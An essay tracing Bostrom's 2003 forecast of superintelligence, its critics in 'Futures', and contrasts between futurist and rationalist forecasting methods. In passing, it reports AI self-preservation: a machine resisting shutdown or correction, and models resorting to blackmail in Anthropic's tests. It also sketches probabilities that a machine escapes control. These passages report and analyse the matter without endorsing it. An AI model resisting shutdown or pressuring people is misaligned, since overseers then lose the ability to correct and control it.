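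An intelligent machine needs hardware, software, and some means of sensing and acting. Bostrom considered sensing and acting trivial, since cameras and robot arms already existed. For the hardware, he used estimates of the brain's processing power that ran from Hans Moravec's 100 million MIPS to 100 billion. A good personal computer managed about 1,000 MIPS and the best supercomputer about 10 million. IBM planned to have a machine with 1 billion by about 2005. The highest estimate for the brain was 100 times that, which takes about 6.6 doublings. Bostrom assumed that each doubling would take two years:

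6.6 doublings × 2 years ≈ 13 years, and 2005 + 13 = 2018

He therefore expected a supercomputer to reach the highest estimate before 2019. IBM's machine was slower than planned, but the American supercomputer Summit reached roughly that speed in June 2018.

Bostrom had much less evidence about the software. He suggested that researchers might work out how the brain learns and copy its methods. The machine would start out like a toddler and need an education. Alternatively, tiny machines might record every connection in a frozen brain, and a computer could then simulate that brain without anybody understanding how it thinks. He admitted that he could not predict rigorously how long either approach would take, and he never said how large a "substantial" probability was. He had been bolder in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), where he argued for expecting superhuman AI within the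 first third of the twenty-first century.

The developers of the leading AI systems of the 2020s trained artificial neural networks on enormous amounts of text and other data, rather than copying the brain in detail or scanning one. But Bostrom was right that the machines would learn from experience instead of following hand-written rules, and he had allowed for methods nobody had thought of yet. His forecast now looks cautious, because by late 2026, a little over halfway through his fifty years, AI systems were completing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day and had solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades.

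Bostrom drew four consequences from human-level AI:

- Copying an artificial mind would cost almost nothing apart from the hardware, so there could soon be a great many of them.
- Machines would quickly pass human ability. If computers kept doubling in speed every two years, then 14 years after matching people they would think 2⁷, or 128, times as fast, even without better software.
- Research in other fields would speed up. So would research on AI itself, unless it became much harder once people had made the easy discoveries.
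- The machines would be agents that could make their own plans, and not just tools.

He added that they might serve as highly capable "slaves" if people could control their motivations, but the article does not discuss how anyone might do that. The condition amounts to the whole alignment problem, much as "docile enough" did in I. J. Good's 1965 paper.

### Doubts about the technology

None of the five commentaries seems to be freely available, so readers without access to the journal depend on the passages Bostrom quoted in his reply. Sotala and Yampolskiy also summarise part of Ellen Jenkins's commentary, but Bostrom's reply is the only open account of those by Steve Fuller, Jerry Ravetz, Graham Molitor and Rakesh Kapoor. Some of the objections may have been stronger in full than in quotation or summary.

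Jenkins agreed that intelligent machines deserved serious attention but doubted they would arrive within fifty years. She thought Bostrom had confused progress towards AI's "immediate and plausible goals" with progress towards autonomous, hyper-intelligent beings. Bostrom replied that he knew most AI researchers had modest aims, and that his argument rested on hardware and neuroscience, not on their goals.

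His reply was fair, but the distinction between modest and grand goals later proved less useful than it had seemed. Developers trained language models on the modest task of predicting the next piece of a text, and the resulting models could translate, write programs and discuss the law. Some of these developers were also openly trying to build a general intelligence.

Jenkins was astonished that Bostrom considered sensing and acting trivial. She wrote that human experience includes culture, social life and emotion, which a video camera does not supply. Bostrom answered that people with severe sensory or motor disabilities can still develop normal minds, with far less input than a camera and microphone provide. This shows that a mind can develop on very little input, but not that a machine could make use of that input, since a deaf and blind child has a human brain and grows up among people.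 Language models have since learned a great deal about culture from text without having a body, which settles much of the argument in Bostrom's favour.

She also accused him of treating intelligence as processing speed. He replied that he had used speed only to estimate the hardware needed. That is true of his argument for a fifty-year timeline, but less true of his argument about what would follow, in which he reasoned that people could no longer compete with machines that think a hundred times faster.

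Jenkins suggested that people's ability to "just be", without thinking, might separate them from thinking machines. Bostrom answered that he had several gadgets in a box under his bed that could do the same.

His answer omits a more important claim of hers. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Jenkins thought a machine would act against people only if somebody programmed it to value itself over them. Eliezer Yudkowsky had already described a counterexample in 2001, an AI with three fixed goals that resists correction without valuing itself at all. The models that resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's tests also count against her claim, because nobody had programmed them to value themselves over people.

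Ravetz, a philosopher of science, thought that anyone who followed the malfunctions of information technology would soon lose their "fantasies" about computers that keep getting smarter. Bostrom took him to mean that larger programs contain more errors, which eventually cancel out the gains from faster computers. He replied that this applied at most to programs made of hand-written rules, which tend to fail completely when something goes slightly wrong. Brains work quite reliably although their cells do not, so a machine modelled on the brain might also tolerate errors.

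Ravetz's argument failed as a forecast of what machines could do. Developers made neural networks thousands of times larger, and the networks became more capable. But AI systems still malfunction by making things up and taking actions nobody asked for. Ravetz saw malfunctions as a reason not to expect powerful machines. They are a greater concern when a machine is useful enough that people rely on it despite them, as Robert Trappl had argued about computerised weapons in the 1980s.

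Molitor, an American forecaster who had held office in the World Future Society, seems to have accepted all of Bostrom's main points, though his title, *Would machines actually cope?*, suggests some doubt. Bostrom corrected him on two details. Molitor had pointed out that there were faster supercomputers than the one in the article, which was four years old by then, and had repeated the myth that people use only a small percentage of their brains.

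### Objections about power and poverty

Fuller, a British-based sociologist, accepted that machines might outsmart people within fifty years but doubted that this would matter as much as Bostrom supposed. He accused Bostrom of seeing history as led "from the front", by elites. Fuller argued that knowledge changes history once a critical mass of reasonably well-off people can use it. He would have taken Bostrom's concerns more seriously if there were reasons to expect that ordinary middle-class people worldwide would have access to superhuman computers.

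Bostrom thought people might get access to AI quickly, because it is cheap to copy. The first AIs might also design the molecular assemblers Eric Drexler had imagined, which could make cheap computers for everyone. But he argued that even a few AIs controlled by a few people could have large effects.

Fuller's condition has largely been met. More than a billion people now use AI, and they did not need molecular assemblers to get it because most already had a phone or computer. But they only have access to a service, and a few companies still control the most capable systems. The question of elites therefore remains open, and building better machines will not resolve it.

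Fuller's general claim about history is doubtful. The atomic bomb changed world politics when only one government had it. A machine that pursued its own goals would not need a critical mass of users either.

Fuller also argued that methods that worked on old problems would probably fail on genuinely new ones, so machines that solved familiar problems faster would not especially impress whoever decides what counts as a person. Bostrom replied that a machine modelled on the brain could use every method people use and any others someone discovered. Machines have since solved problems that people could not, so this part of Fuller's objection is out of date, but their success has so far done little to make anyone treat them as legal persons.

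Kapoor's objection was moral and followed from his view of the profession. In *Future as fantasy* (2001), he had criticised futures studies from the standpoint of poor and marginalised people, arguing that Western perspectives and the concerns of the rich and of corporations dominated the field. In 2003 he did not dispute Bostrom's forecast but thought human-level AI was undesirable. He asked whether it would help the 1.2 billion people living on less than a dollar a day, or do anything about climate change, war and terrorism.

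Bostrom replied that this was a very high standard for a new technology. Even slight progress on one of these problems could be hugely valuable, and he thought superintelligence had a better chance than almost any other technology of solving all of them at once. He is right about the standard, since a malaria vaccine is worth having even though it does not prevent wars. But the owners of a technology that could help the poor may not use it that way. A company whose AI system could design a cheap drug for a disease of poor countries might still prefer to work on baldness. Kapoor's question is therefore about as open in late 2026 as it was in 2003, although the machines are far better.

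### What nobody proposed

Kapoor also wrote that AI is "value-less and soul-less" and has no link with human moral or spiritual values. This comes close to stating the alignment problem, because if people build such a machine anyway, somebody has to work out how to give it values that people can live with. Kapoor concluded only that the machine was undesirable.

Bostrom quoted the remark but answered only the questions about poverty that followed it. His ethics paper of the same year dealt with a superintelligence's goals, but he included none of that in his answer to the futurists.

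He agreed with Kapoor that machine intelligence carried considerable risks, but pointed out that it might also reduce other risks. He wrote that whether it would raise or lower the total risk was beyond the scope of both his article and his reply. If it raised the total, people would still have to weigh the increase against the benefits. If the risks outweighed the benefits, they would have to ask whether slowing AI down would make it safer. These are sensible questions about whether and when to build the machine, but someone could answer them all without knowing how to give it the right goals.

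Bostrom's audience may explain some of this, since he was trying to persuade sceptical readers that intelligent machines were possible at all. Jenkins had complained that the word "outsmart" in Bostrom's title made the machines sound like plotters against humanity, and Bostrom conceded that the title was unfortunate. Discussing machines with dangerous goals might have lost him more readers.

Ravetz wanted immediate action, and he valued the article as a warning that would let people start outlining "the lines of struggle". Bostrom was wary of this because people understood so little about the consequences of AI, and he wanted them to keep open minds and not take sides too early. Ravetz seems to have had a political contest in mind, while Bostrom wanted a discussion, but neither suggested a technical question that somebody could start work on.

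Molitor agreed with Bostrom, but a futurist could accept all three of Bostrom's claims, believe that the machines might arrive within fifty years and matter enormously, and still return to his usual work in good conscience. Bostrom had asked only for serious attention, which futurists could give by adding AI to their scenarios.

### Later articles in *Futures*

*Futures* returned to the subject in 2015 with a review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In the review, *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015) made the argument missing from the 2003 debate, that keeping highly intelligent machines safe would be hard enough to justify serious research immediately, even if the machines were decades away.

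Twelve years after Jenkins's argument appeared, Brundage explained two ideas from the book that together answer it. The first, familiar from Bostrom's paperclip machine, is that a highly intelligent machine can have almost any goal, even counting the blades of grass in a yard. The second is that machines with very different goals would still find some of the same things useful, including staying in operation and acquiring resources. Even a machine built to count grass has a reason to resist being switched off, because it could not count afterwards.

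Brundage did not think Bostrom had settled how fast machines would improve. He cited the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so no single project is likely to get far ahead of the rest of the world, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who thought growing complexity might limit machine intelligence as it limits human intelligence. He also complained that Bostrom's book had little on how to get competing companies to cooperate on safety. Kapoor could probably have accepted Brundage's suggestion that people might need to design and govern AI more democratically whether or not superintelligence ever arrived.

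Eight years later, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2023) brought the control of AI into a futures study, *Examining the differential risk from high-level artificial intelligence*. They asked experts to rate the likelihood and impact of different AI developments and found increased concern about alignment failures.

But objections like Fuller and Kapoor's also continued. Richard Slaughter, who had criticised the World Future Society in 2008, responded to ChatGPT from a critical futurist's perspective in *Human agency and the technoscientific dilemma* (Slaughter, 2024), published in *Futures*. He granted that the long-term risks were "quite possibly existential" but wrote mostly about the companies, arguing that they had taken other people's work without permission and released a disruptive product without consulting any outside authority. He also considered "AI" a misleading term and preferred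 "machine learning".

Much of his criticism concerns what the companies did, so it would still apply if their machines were much less capable. It is also compatible with concern about alignment, since a company that releases products carelessly is unlikely to be careful about the goals those products have. But even if a government made every company pay its authors and ask permission before a launch, the engineers would still need a way to find out what their system was going to do.

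### Fuller and the cyborgs

Fuller also responded to *Superintelligence*, in a 2015 essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. In 2003 he had doubted that superhuman machines would matter much unless ordinary people could use them. Now he argued that Bostrom underestimated people's ability to adapt.

Fuller found the book surprisingly cautious for the work of a transhumanist. Bostrom wanted to prevent the worst outcomes, while Fuller wanted to ask what opportunities a disaster might open up. Fuller thought a catastrophe was much more likely to kill a substantial part of humanity than all of it. He took as his model Herman Kahn, who had speculated that people might become more tolerant of biological differences after a nuclear war, because radiation would cause so many mutations. Fuller advised imagining that some catastrophes had already happened and redesigning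 society so that it could carry on. His example was the internet, since the American military had wanted scientists to be able to communicate after an attack.

This is good advice for disasters that leave people in charge of what remains. But Kahn had rejected his own Doomsday Machine partly because it gave no one a chance to intervene, and a superintelligence with the wrong goal would pose the same problem. Fuller also wrote that the Cold War "succeeded on its own terms", because none of the worst scenarios came true. That may have been partly luck, and it is little evidence of how well people would have adapted if one had come true.

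Fuller then asked, "Where are the cyborgs in this doomsday scenario?" He thought Bostrom separated people and machines too sharply, when people might merge with their machines or move their minds into computers. But a badly chosen goal in a machine would still be a problem for someone whose brain was joined to it. Merging helps only if the human part keeps some control over the result, and Fuller did not explain how it would.

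He expected people to come to want whatever world seemed most likely, because wanting it made them feel secure. Whether humanity successfully survived a technological upheaval would then depend largely on whether the next generation had changed its values enough to approve of the outcome. He acknowledged that those who died, or who kept their old values, might disagree.

Fuller expected people's values to adjust to the machine, which is the reverse of what alignment researchers try to achieve. People have adjusted to cars and telephones, but if the test is whether people approve afterwards, a machine could pass it by changing what they approve of. For example, Yudkowsky's imaginary AI that offered to rewire its programmer's brain would have passed.

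## Two sets of rules for reasoning about the future compared

In the 2003 debate, Nick Bostrom argued from a "substantial probability" that machines would outsmart people, while Rakesh Kapoor asked which people the machines would help. They disagreed both about machines and about what makes a good argument about the future. Bostrom's side could work out its rules in public on the blog Overcoming Bias, which started in 2006 with Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky as its main writers. LessWrong grew out of it in 2009, and the rationalist community formed around the two blogs. The long-term future was one of the community's favourite subjects, so it soon had its own rules for reasoning about the future, something futurists had been doing for forty years.

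| | Futures studies | Rationalist community |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Form of the answer | Several contrasting futures | One set of probabilities |
| Test of good work | It helps the people who use it | It scores well once people know the outcome |
| People to consult | Those with a stake in the matter | Those with a record of good forecasts |
| Values | A subject for open argument | An input to a calculation |
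| Extreme events | "Wild cards" to imagine and prepare for | Probability multiplied by the size of the loss |
| Place of argument | Journals | Blogs and forums |

The columns describe tendencies. The 1964 RAND panels gave probabilities, and rationalists tell stories all the time.

### Several futures or one set of probabilities

A scenario planner might give a client four stories about 2040 and decline to say which is most likely. A rationalist would want the planner to assign probabilities to the four stories and to a fifth possibility, "something else", that add up to 100%. Shell's planners found that stories make it easier for people to consider a future they dislike. With probabilities, a client can compare the dangers with one another and with the cost of preventing them.

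The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied expert forecasts since the 1980s, warned in a class published by Edge (2015) that scenarios can lead people to give too much probability to too many possibilities. A manager who reads each of the four stories on a different day might give each one a 40% chance, for a total of 160%. He would notice this if he had to write the four numbers side by side, but a planner who avoids probabilities never asks him to.

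Assigning probabilities to futures has a different drawback, because it draws everyone towards the one that seems most likely. Hanson made this point when defending his years of work on a future in which people copy human brains into computers. Critics told him that ordinary AI was more probable. According to *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?*, he replied that perhaps 100 times as many people were working on ordinary AI, although it was probably not 100 times as likely. He also argued that thinkers should spread their attention more evenly than the probabilities are spread, since the first people to study a scenario make the easy discoveries.

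Hanson's conclusion holds only if the returns from studying a scenario fall fast enough. Suppose the benefit grows with the square root of the effort, so that four times the effort brings twice the benefit. If one scenario is three times as likely as another, the best plan gives it nine times the effort, which spreads effort less evenly than probability. If each doubling of effort instead adds the same benefit, the best plan gives the likelier scenario three times the effort, in proportion to its probability. For Hanson to be right, returns must fall faster than that. They may do so in some subjects, which would give a rationalist a reason to study several futures, as futurists do.

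### Yudkowsky on detail and fiction

Yudkowsky's main complaint about futurists was that they added too much detail. His essay *Burdensome Details* (September 2007) starts from the rule of probability that two events cannot be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. People often break this rule, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

In a 1982 experiment, one group of professional forecasters estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although relations could break down for many reasons besides Poland. An extra detail makes a story sound more like the kind of thing that happens, so a futurist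 can make a forecast more convincing by adding details that make it less likely to come true.

Imagine a story in which home robots become cheap, most families buy one, the robots put care workers out of work, the government taxes robots, and the tax pays for a basic income. Suppose each step has an 80% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

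The story is twice as likely to fail at some step as to come true, but a reader who averages the probabilities of the five steps will think it 80% likely.

Yudkowsky wanted people to treat each added detail as making a forecast less likely, instead of averaging the details' probabilities. If one detail has a 1-in-2 chance and an unrelated one has a 1-in-16 chance, both together have a 1-in-32 chance. He thought the word "and" should alarm forecasters, and that they should ask how anyone could know each detail. For example, when somebody described a nanotechnological war that began after China rejected an arms agreement, he wanted to know why the country would be China.

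The New Atlantis (2009) reported on a talk in which he made the same argument, and called the argument ridiculous because plausible does not mean probable. The distinction is fair, but the forecasters in the 1982 experiment were estimating probabilities and still gave the less probable event the higher estimate.

A better defence is that the mention of Poland may alert a forecaster to an invasion he hadn't considered, and he may realise that it is quite likely. His higher estimate is then partly reasonable, and the other group lacked the imagination that a scenario exercise tries to supply. But a forecaster who has thought of Poland should also raise his estimate of a diplomatic break for any reason. Stories help people find possibilities but also lead them to overrate the ones they find.

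Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, two of the best-known futurists, understood the rule. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes them as saying that a surprise-free projection could be "most probable" and "still be quite improbable". They wrote that its probability might be far below one in a hundred and still be higher than that of any of 999 alternatives. So Yudkowsky's criticism fits careless futurists better than it fits the founders.

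The rule also applies to the rationalists' own fears. For machines to take over, somebody has to build a capable enough machine, give it a wrong goal, fail to notice in time and then be unable to stop it. If each step has an 80% chance, the chance of all four is about 41%. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that he felt less nervous about claims with disjunctive support, meaning several arguments, any one of which would be enough. If a machine could escape control in three unrelated ways, each with a 30% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A critic would ask whether the three ways are really unrelated. If all of them require a machine that resists correction, and engineers can easily build one that doesn't, none of the three would work.

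A month after the essay on detail, Yudkowsky wrote about stories in general in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He complained that more than half the time he raised the subject of advanced AI, people answered with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He also argued that a story cannot express uncertainty, because the author has to choose what happens even when the characters don't know. To show this, he wrote a parody in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%.

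He thought people treated the films as historical cases without believing them, reasoning as if a clever AI had already led to nuclear war on some other planet. Somebody who starts by asking "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" also takes the question from a film, and skips the work of finding out which possibilities deserve attention, including the many kinds of mind that people might build.

Scenario planners also find it hard to express uncertainty within a single story, so they write several to show that they have not settled on one. This works only for the uncertainties on which the stories differ. For example, none of Sohail Inayatullah's four robot scenarios contained a machine that people needed protection from.

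Yudkowsky was also a keen storyteller, and his story of an AI that converts the Midwest into copies of somebody's parents is as vivid as anything in *The Futurist*. But he used it to show that a design could fail. One possible case is enough for that, so he did not need to predict the exact circumstances of a failure.

### Keeping score

Once a forecaster gives a number, other people can score it. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

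score = (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who says 50% for every event scores 0.25 each time. The scorer averages the results over many forecasts because a single good score may be luck.

Squaring the errors removes the incentive to exaggerate. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 if he reports 70%, and a worse score of 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 if he claims to be certain.

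The formula cannot score a scenario that has no probability attached. Suppose a planner's story about an oil shock comes true. If he privately gave it a 60% chance, his score is 0.16. If he gave it 5%, his score is 0.90, which is terrible. His client cannot tell which score he deserves, and he may not know either. If the shock never comes, he isn't penalized, because he never said it would.

Hanson thought people in the forecasting business had little reason to want their predictions scored. In a letter to the *Wilson Quarterly*, Hanson (2006) observed that the futures specialists in its issue on the future were "careful not to make any predictions", while the other contributors made dramatic ones, knowing that nobody was likely to check. The printed letter reads almost as a compliment to the specialists, because it says they were cautious because they expected to be assessed. In the version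 Hanson had submitted, their caution was one of his worries.

Hanson developed the argument in *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (2011), an essay for the website Cato Unbound. He had tried to sell companies internal prediction markets, in which employees forecast things like sales and completion dates. The companies usually accepted that the markets were cheap and more accurate, but still did not want them. He concluded that customers wanted forecasts for reasons other than accuracy. Readers like to associate themselves with an impressive pundit. Managers want their staff to think a deadline is achievable but not certain, and an accurate estimate can undermine that belief. If a project fails, its manager will not want a record showing that respected colleagues had doubted it.

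Yudkowsky offered a similar theory about readers in the LessWrong post *Futuristic Predictions as Consumable Goods*. He thought people enjoy predictions when they read them, for the delight or the horror, and do not use them later as advice. His example was the columnist Thomas Friedman, who said eight times between 2003 and 2007 that the next six months would be critical in Iraq.

Hanson's evidence was mostly anecdote, and some of it came from his own failed sales. His explanation also covers pundits, professors and managers in general, so it does not show that futurists were worse than anyone else. But it fits what happened at Shell, where managers admired the first scenarios and mostly did not act on them.

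His remedy was betting, which forces two people to define their disagreement and leaves a record of who was right. He wanted governments to legalise such bets and people to be ashamed of refusing them. Betting would work well for oil prices but works badly for human extinction, the outcome that worried Yudkowsky most, because nobody would be alive to collect.

### What a scenario is for

Futurists reply that a scenario is meant to change a decision. Suppose planners tell a city a story in which its old dam bursts. The city repairs the dam, and it holds. The story was very useful even though it did not come true. A forecaster could have given two probabilities that the dam would burst, 30% without repairs and 2% with them, but only one of these can be scored, since the city either repairs the dam or leaves it alone.

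The philosopher Virmajoki generalizes this reply in *The shining* (2026), arguing that a method has to be useful for its goal. If the goal is to make people reflect on cultural change, he writes, the lack of a precise forecast "is no argument against the method". But he notes that policymakers often want a single reliable forecast from futurists and get several scenarios instead.

Virmajoki also questions futurists by their own standards. Causal layered analysis assumes that its four layers shape how people think about the future, and he asks what evidence would show this. It would make no sense to judge the method on accurate predictions, since it doesn't aim to make them. Likewise, if a project builds its stories from interviews, someone should check that they are solid enough for how people use them.

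The usefulness of scenarios can also be measured. A company could give scenarios to half its divisions and ordinary forecasts to the rest, then compare their decisions after five years. Leading business professors told Hanson that companies were usually not interested in such experiments. Without them, a futurist has little to go on except whether the client was pleased, and an exciting session can please a client even if it doesn't improve the company's decisions.

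### What the records show

The best evidence on the value of scoring forecasts comes from Tetlock. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he asked experts questions such as whether a ruling party would keep its majority. Each question had mutually exclusive answers that covered every possible outcome, so he could compare the experts with a baseline that gave each answer an equal chance, which he called a "dart-throwing chimp". Many experts were barely more accurate than this baseline. "Hedgehogs", who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, were much less accurate than the baseline. "Foxes", who draw on many ideas, were more accurate than hedgehogs.

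In *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011), Dan Gardner and Tetlock proposed a contest between forecasting methods as one way to improve forecasting. The American intelligence agencies' research arm ran one from 2011 to 2015. According to *Asking Better Questions* (Dardaman and Gupta, 2023), Tetlock and Barbara Mellers recruited volunteers online, picked the best 2% and put these "superforecasters" into teams. The teams won easily, even against intelligence analysts. Superforecasters tended to think in numbers, treat their beliefs as hypotheses and change their minds when the facts changed.

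The scoring rule identified good forecasters whom nobody would have picked by reputation, which was a real achievement. But the founders of alignment research were not obviously good forecasters. Yudkowsky is close to a pure hedgehog, and his 1999 plan called for a self-improving AI by 2010 at the latest. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an impression that a "dramatic and seemingly overconfident belief" about technology guided each stage of his career. Someone who funded only people with good scores would probably have turned him down. In a limited defence of hedgehogs, the economist John Cochrane replied to Gardner and Tetlock that a few simple principles may be the best guide available in a complicated subject.

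The tournament also provides little evidence about forecasting over the longer periods that interest futurists. Most of its questions were about events one to six months ahead, as Muehlhauser notes in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019). Some questions in Tetlock's earlier project covered 25 years, but the "long-term" results in his 2005 book were mostly for three to five years. Accuracy fell towards chance over that range, though by less than Muehlhauser had initially assumed. In 2023 Tetlock and others published results for forecasts of up to 25 years, in which specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes in national borders.

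Muehlhauser wanted to know how accurate past forecasts of ten years or more had been, and commissioned a study, but he found it hard to learn anything. Many forecasts were too vague to judge. For example, one forecast in the 1964 RAND study was that automation would advance by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and he asked whether a machine that could only pass IQ tests would count. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and hardly any studies had a plan for checking their results, so participants had little reason to try hard. There was also usually no simple rival method to compare the forecasts with, so the accurate ones might just have been easy to make.

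Rationalists cannot show that their methods work for forecasts thirty years ahead, and futurists who say such forecasting is impossible cannot show that it is. Muehlhauser's employer, Open Philanthropy, decided to keep making numerical long-range forecasts so that it might eventually find out whether they can be accurate.

Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations in *The Year 2000* are among the easier forecasts to score. Richard Albright had eight experts rate each one on a scale from "Bingo" to "What?", short for "What were they thinking?" They judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. They gave very high ratings to cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business, and very low ratings to human hibernation.

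Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive. He points to their second list, of "less likely" developments, for which they would have accepted bets at odds of up to five to one on. That is a probability of 83%, so they must have given the first list more. If they gave each of the hundred a 90% chance and 45 came true, their Brier score is:

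0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.0045 + 0.4455 = 0.45

Someone who knew nothing and assigned 50% to each of the hundred forecasts would have scored 0.25. Kahn and Wiener might object that their book denied trying to predict "any particular aspect of the future", and Muehlhauser allows that they may have meant something weaker. But even if they had meant 75% for each forecast, they would have scored about 0.34, which is worse than 0.25.

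An informal count by Richardson found a lower success rate, with 27 hits and 22 partial hits among 135 forecasts, together 36%. The 135 forecasts apparently came from all three of the book's lists. If so, the total is a little unfair, because the third list consisted of ten radical possibilities that Kahn and Wiener did not expect to happen by 2000.

Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, reached a more favorable conclusion from predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. A reader immediately disputed the grading of Heinlein's 1949 prediction that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. The graders had marked it incorrect, although Yuri Gagarin orbited the earth in 1961. Scores depend on such decisions, which may not be apparent from a precise number.

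Futurists sometimes examine their own mistakes. *What we got wrong*, from the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), criticises a 2012 EU report that expected the world of 2030 to be friendlier to democracy. It attributes this error to the mood of the Arab Spring. The diagnosis is useful, but it does not show how wrong the report was, because "more likely to favour democracy" could mean almost any probability.

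### The people to ask

European foresight projects increasingly involve people with a stake in the outcome and researchers from several disciplines and countries. Shala (2018), in *Foresight and Social Epistemology*, explains that organisers hope this will promote joint action and democratic procedures. When a town plans its next thirty years, its residents know things that outside forecasters do not, and they are more likely to carry out a plan they helped to make. But nobody chose them for their forecasting accuracy, and a group may agree on a future mainly because it offends no one present.

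Rationalists prefer forecasters with a good record. In Asterisk's *How Not To Predict The Future*, a practising forecaster even advises knowing something about a subject, "but not too much", to avoid bias. This advice makes sense for a question about elections in Myanmar, where a forecaster can start from how often similar governments keep their promises. It makes less clear sense for questions about machines more capable than people, because there are no earlier cases to count.

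Shala asks how anyone could tell whether foresight is valid. The European Parliament relies on scientists for its foresight work, but she points out that a respected institution can lend a study its authority without improving the methods. She proposes rules for criticism instead of scores, under which researchers open their procedures and values to challenge. People can apply these rules today to a forecast about 2050, but a forecast can be well argued and openly discussed, and so satisfy the rules, and still be wrong.

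### Values and extreme outcomes

Shala and most futurists think values belong in foresight, since somebody has to say which futures are preferable. Rationalists more often settle the values first and then calculate. This is especially true of effective altruists, whose movement overlaps with the rationalists' and tries to do as much good as possible with a given amount of money or time. They rank causes by importance, tractability (how much progress people can make) and neglectedness.

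For *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) interviewed people in the movement and concluded that such rankings contain value judgements. For example, counting improved lives per dollar tends to favour deworming pills over a public health system.

Taillandier and colleagues also traced how AI safety became a priority. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky declined to recommend a grant to Yudkowsky's institute, partly because few people who ought to understand the subject endorsed it. Later he decided that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that he knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about the risks than Bostrom and the institute's staff. In 2015 Open Philanthropy reversed its position on both the institute and AI safety. Taillandier and colleagues argue that this decision relied heavily on intuition,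 which seems right. Still, people who had agreed in advance to accept whatever conclusion the argument supported could move a lot of money to an odd cause within a few years, which is much harder for a profession that treats values as permanently open to debate.

The two sides also handle extreme events differently. Futurists call an unlikely event with enormous effects a wild card. They ask a group to imagine it, look for early signs and consider how to cope. Nobody has to believe the event will happen, so people can discuss strange possibilities without embarrassment. But the exercise doesn't establish how much to spend on preparing for the event, and the wild card can easily remain an entertaining addition at the end of a report about something else.

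Rationalists multiply the probability of a loss by its size. If there is a 1% chance that something will kill all eight billion people, the expected loss is 80 million lives. A project that reduces the chance from 1% to 0.99% saves 800,000 lives on average, which would justify a large budget even though the project will almost certainly make no difference. By this reasoning, a large enough loss is a reason to start work on an improbable event. But if the project reduces the chance by only a thousandth as much, it saves 800 lives on average, and nobody can measure which figure is right. One of the effective altruists whom Taillandier and colleagues interviewed called big expected values "kind of like magic numbers" and gave most of his donations to fight malaria. The philosopher Peter Singer, who inspired much of the movement, also had reservations about putting the risk of extinction ahead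 of poverty. Kapoor had raised much the same objection in *Futures*, and the calculation did not resolve it.

### Journals and blogs

Bostrom's article took four years to appear in *Futures*, whereas a stranger could object to a LessWrong post within the hour, as Karnofsky's reader did. Blogs also suited unfinished work. *Futurism's Track Record*, a LessWrong post, recommends building a quantitative model even if you do not believe the result, because other people can then criticize its individual parts. This is worthwhile only if other people will read the model and respond.

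Journals gave futurists peer review, a permanent record and some standing in universities, but they did not guarantee progress. Virmajoki describes a dispute in two special issues of *Futures*, in 2008 and 2010, over an approach called integral futures. Richard Slaughter had argued that practitioners' own level of personal development determines how well they use a method. Virmajoki asks what would follow if somebody below the required level got useful results, and finds no answer. He thinks such debates produced much argument and little insight.

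Blogs had the opposite weakness. Their readers largely shared the writer's assumptions, nobody had to know the older literature, and a gifted writer could become an authority without any outsider checking their work. Most academics also ignored blogs, so people close to the community had to write papers to reach them. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) is one such paper. It presents tools for judging a prediction by the kind of argument behind it and tries them on five cases, starting with the 1956 Dartmouth conference that gave AI its name. These tools usefully supplement scoring because people can use them to criticise a prediction before its date arrives.

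### The 2022 tournament on existential risk

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament on the question that divided superforecasters and subject experts. It involved 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, climate, disease or extinction risks in general. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in separate teams of superforecasters or experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The most distant questions could not be scored until 2100, so the organisers also rewarded people for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

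The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. These are the median probabilities of catastrophe and extinction by 2100:

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% (AI experts) |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) |

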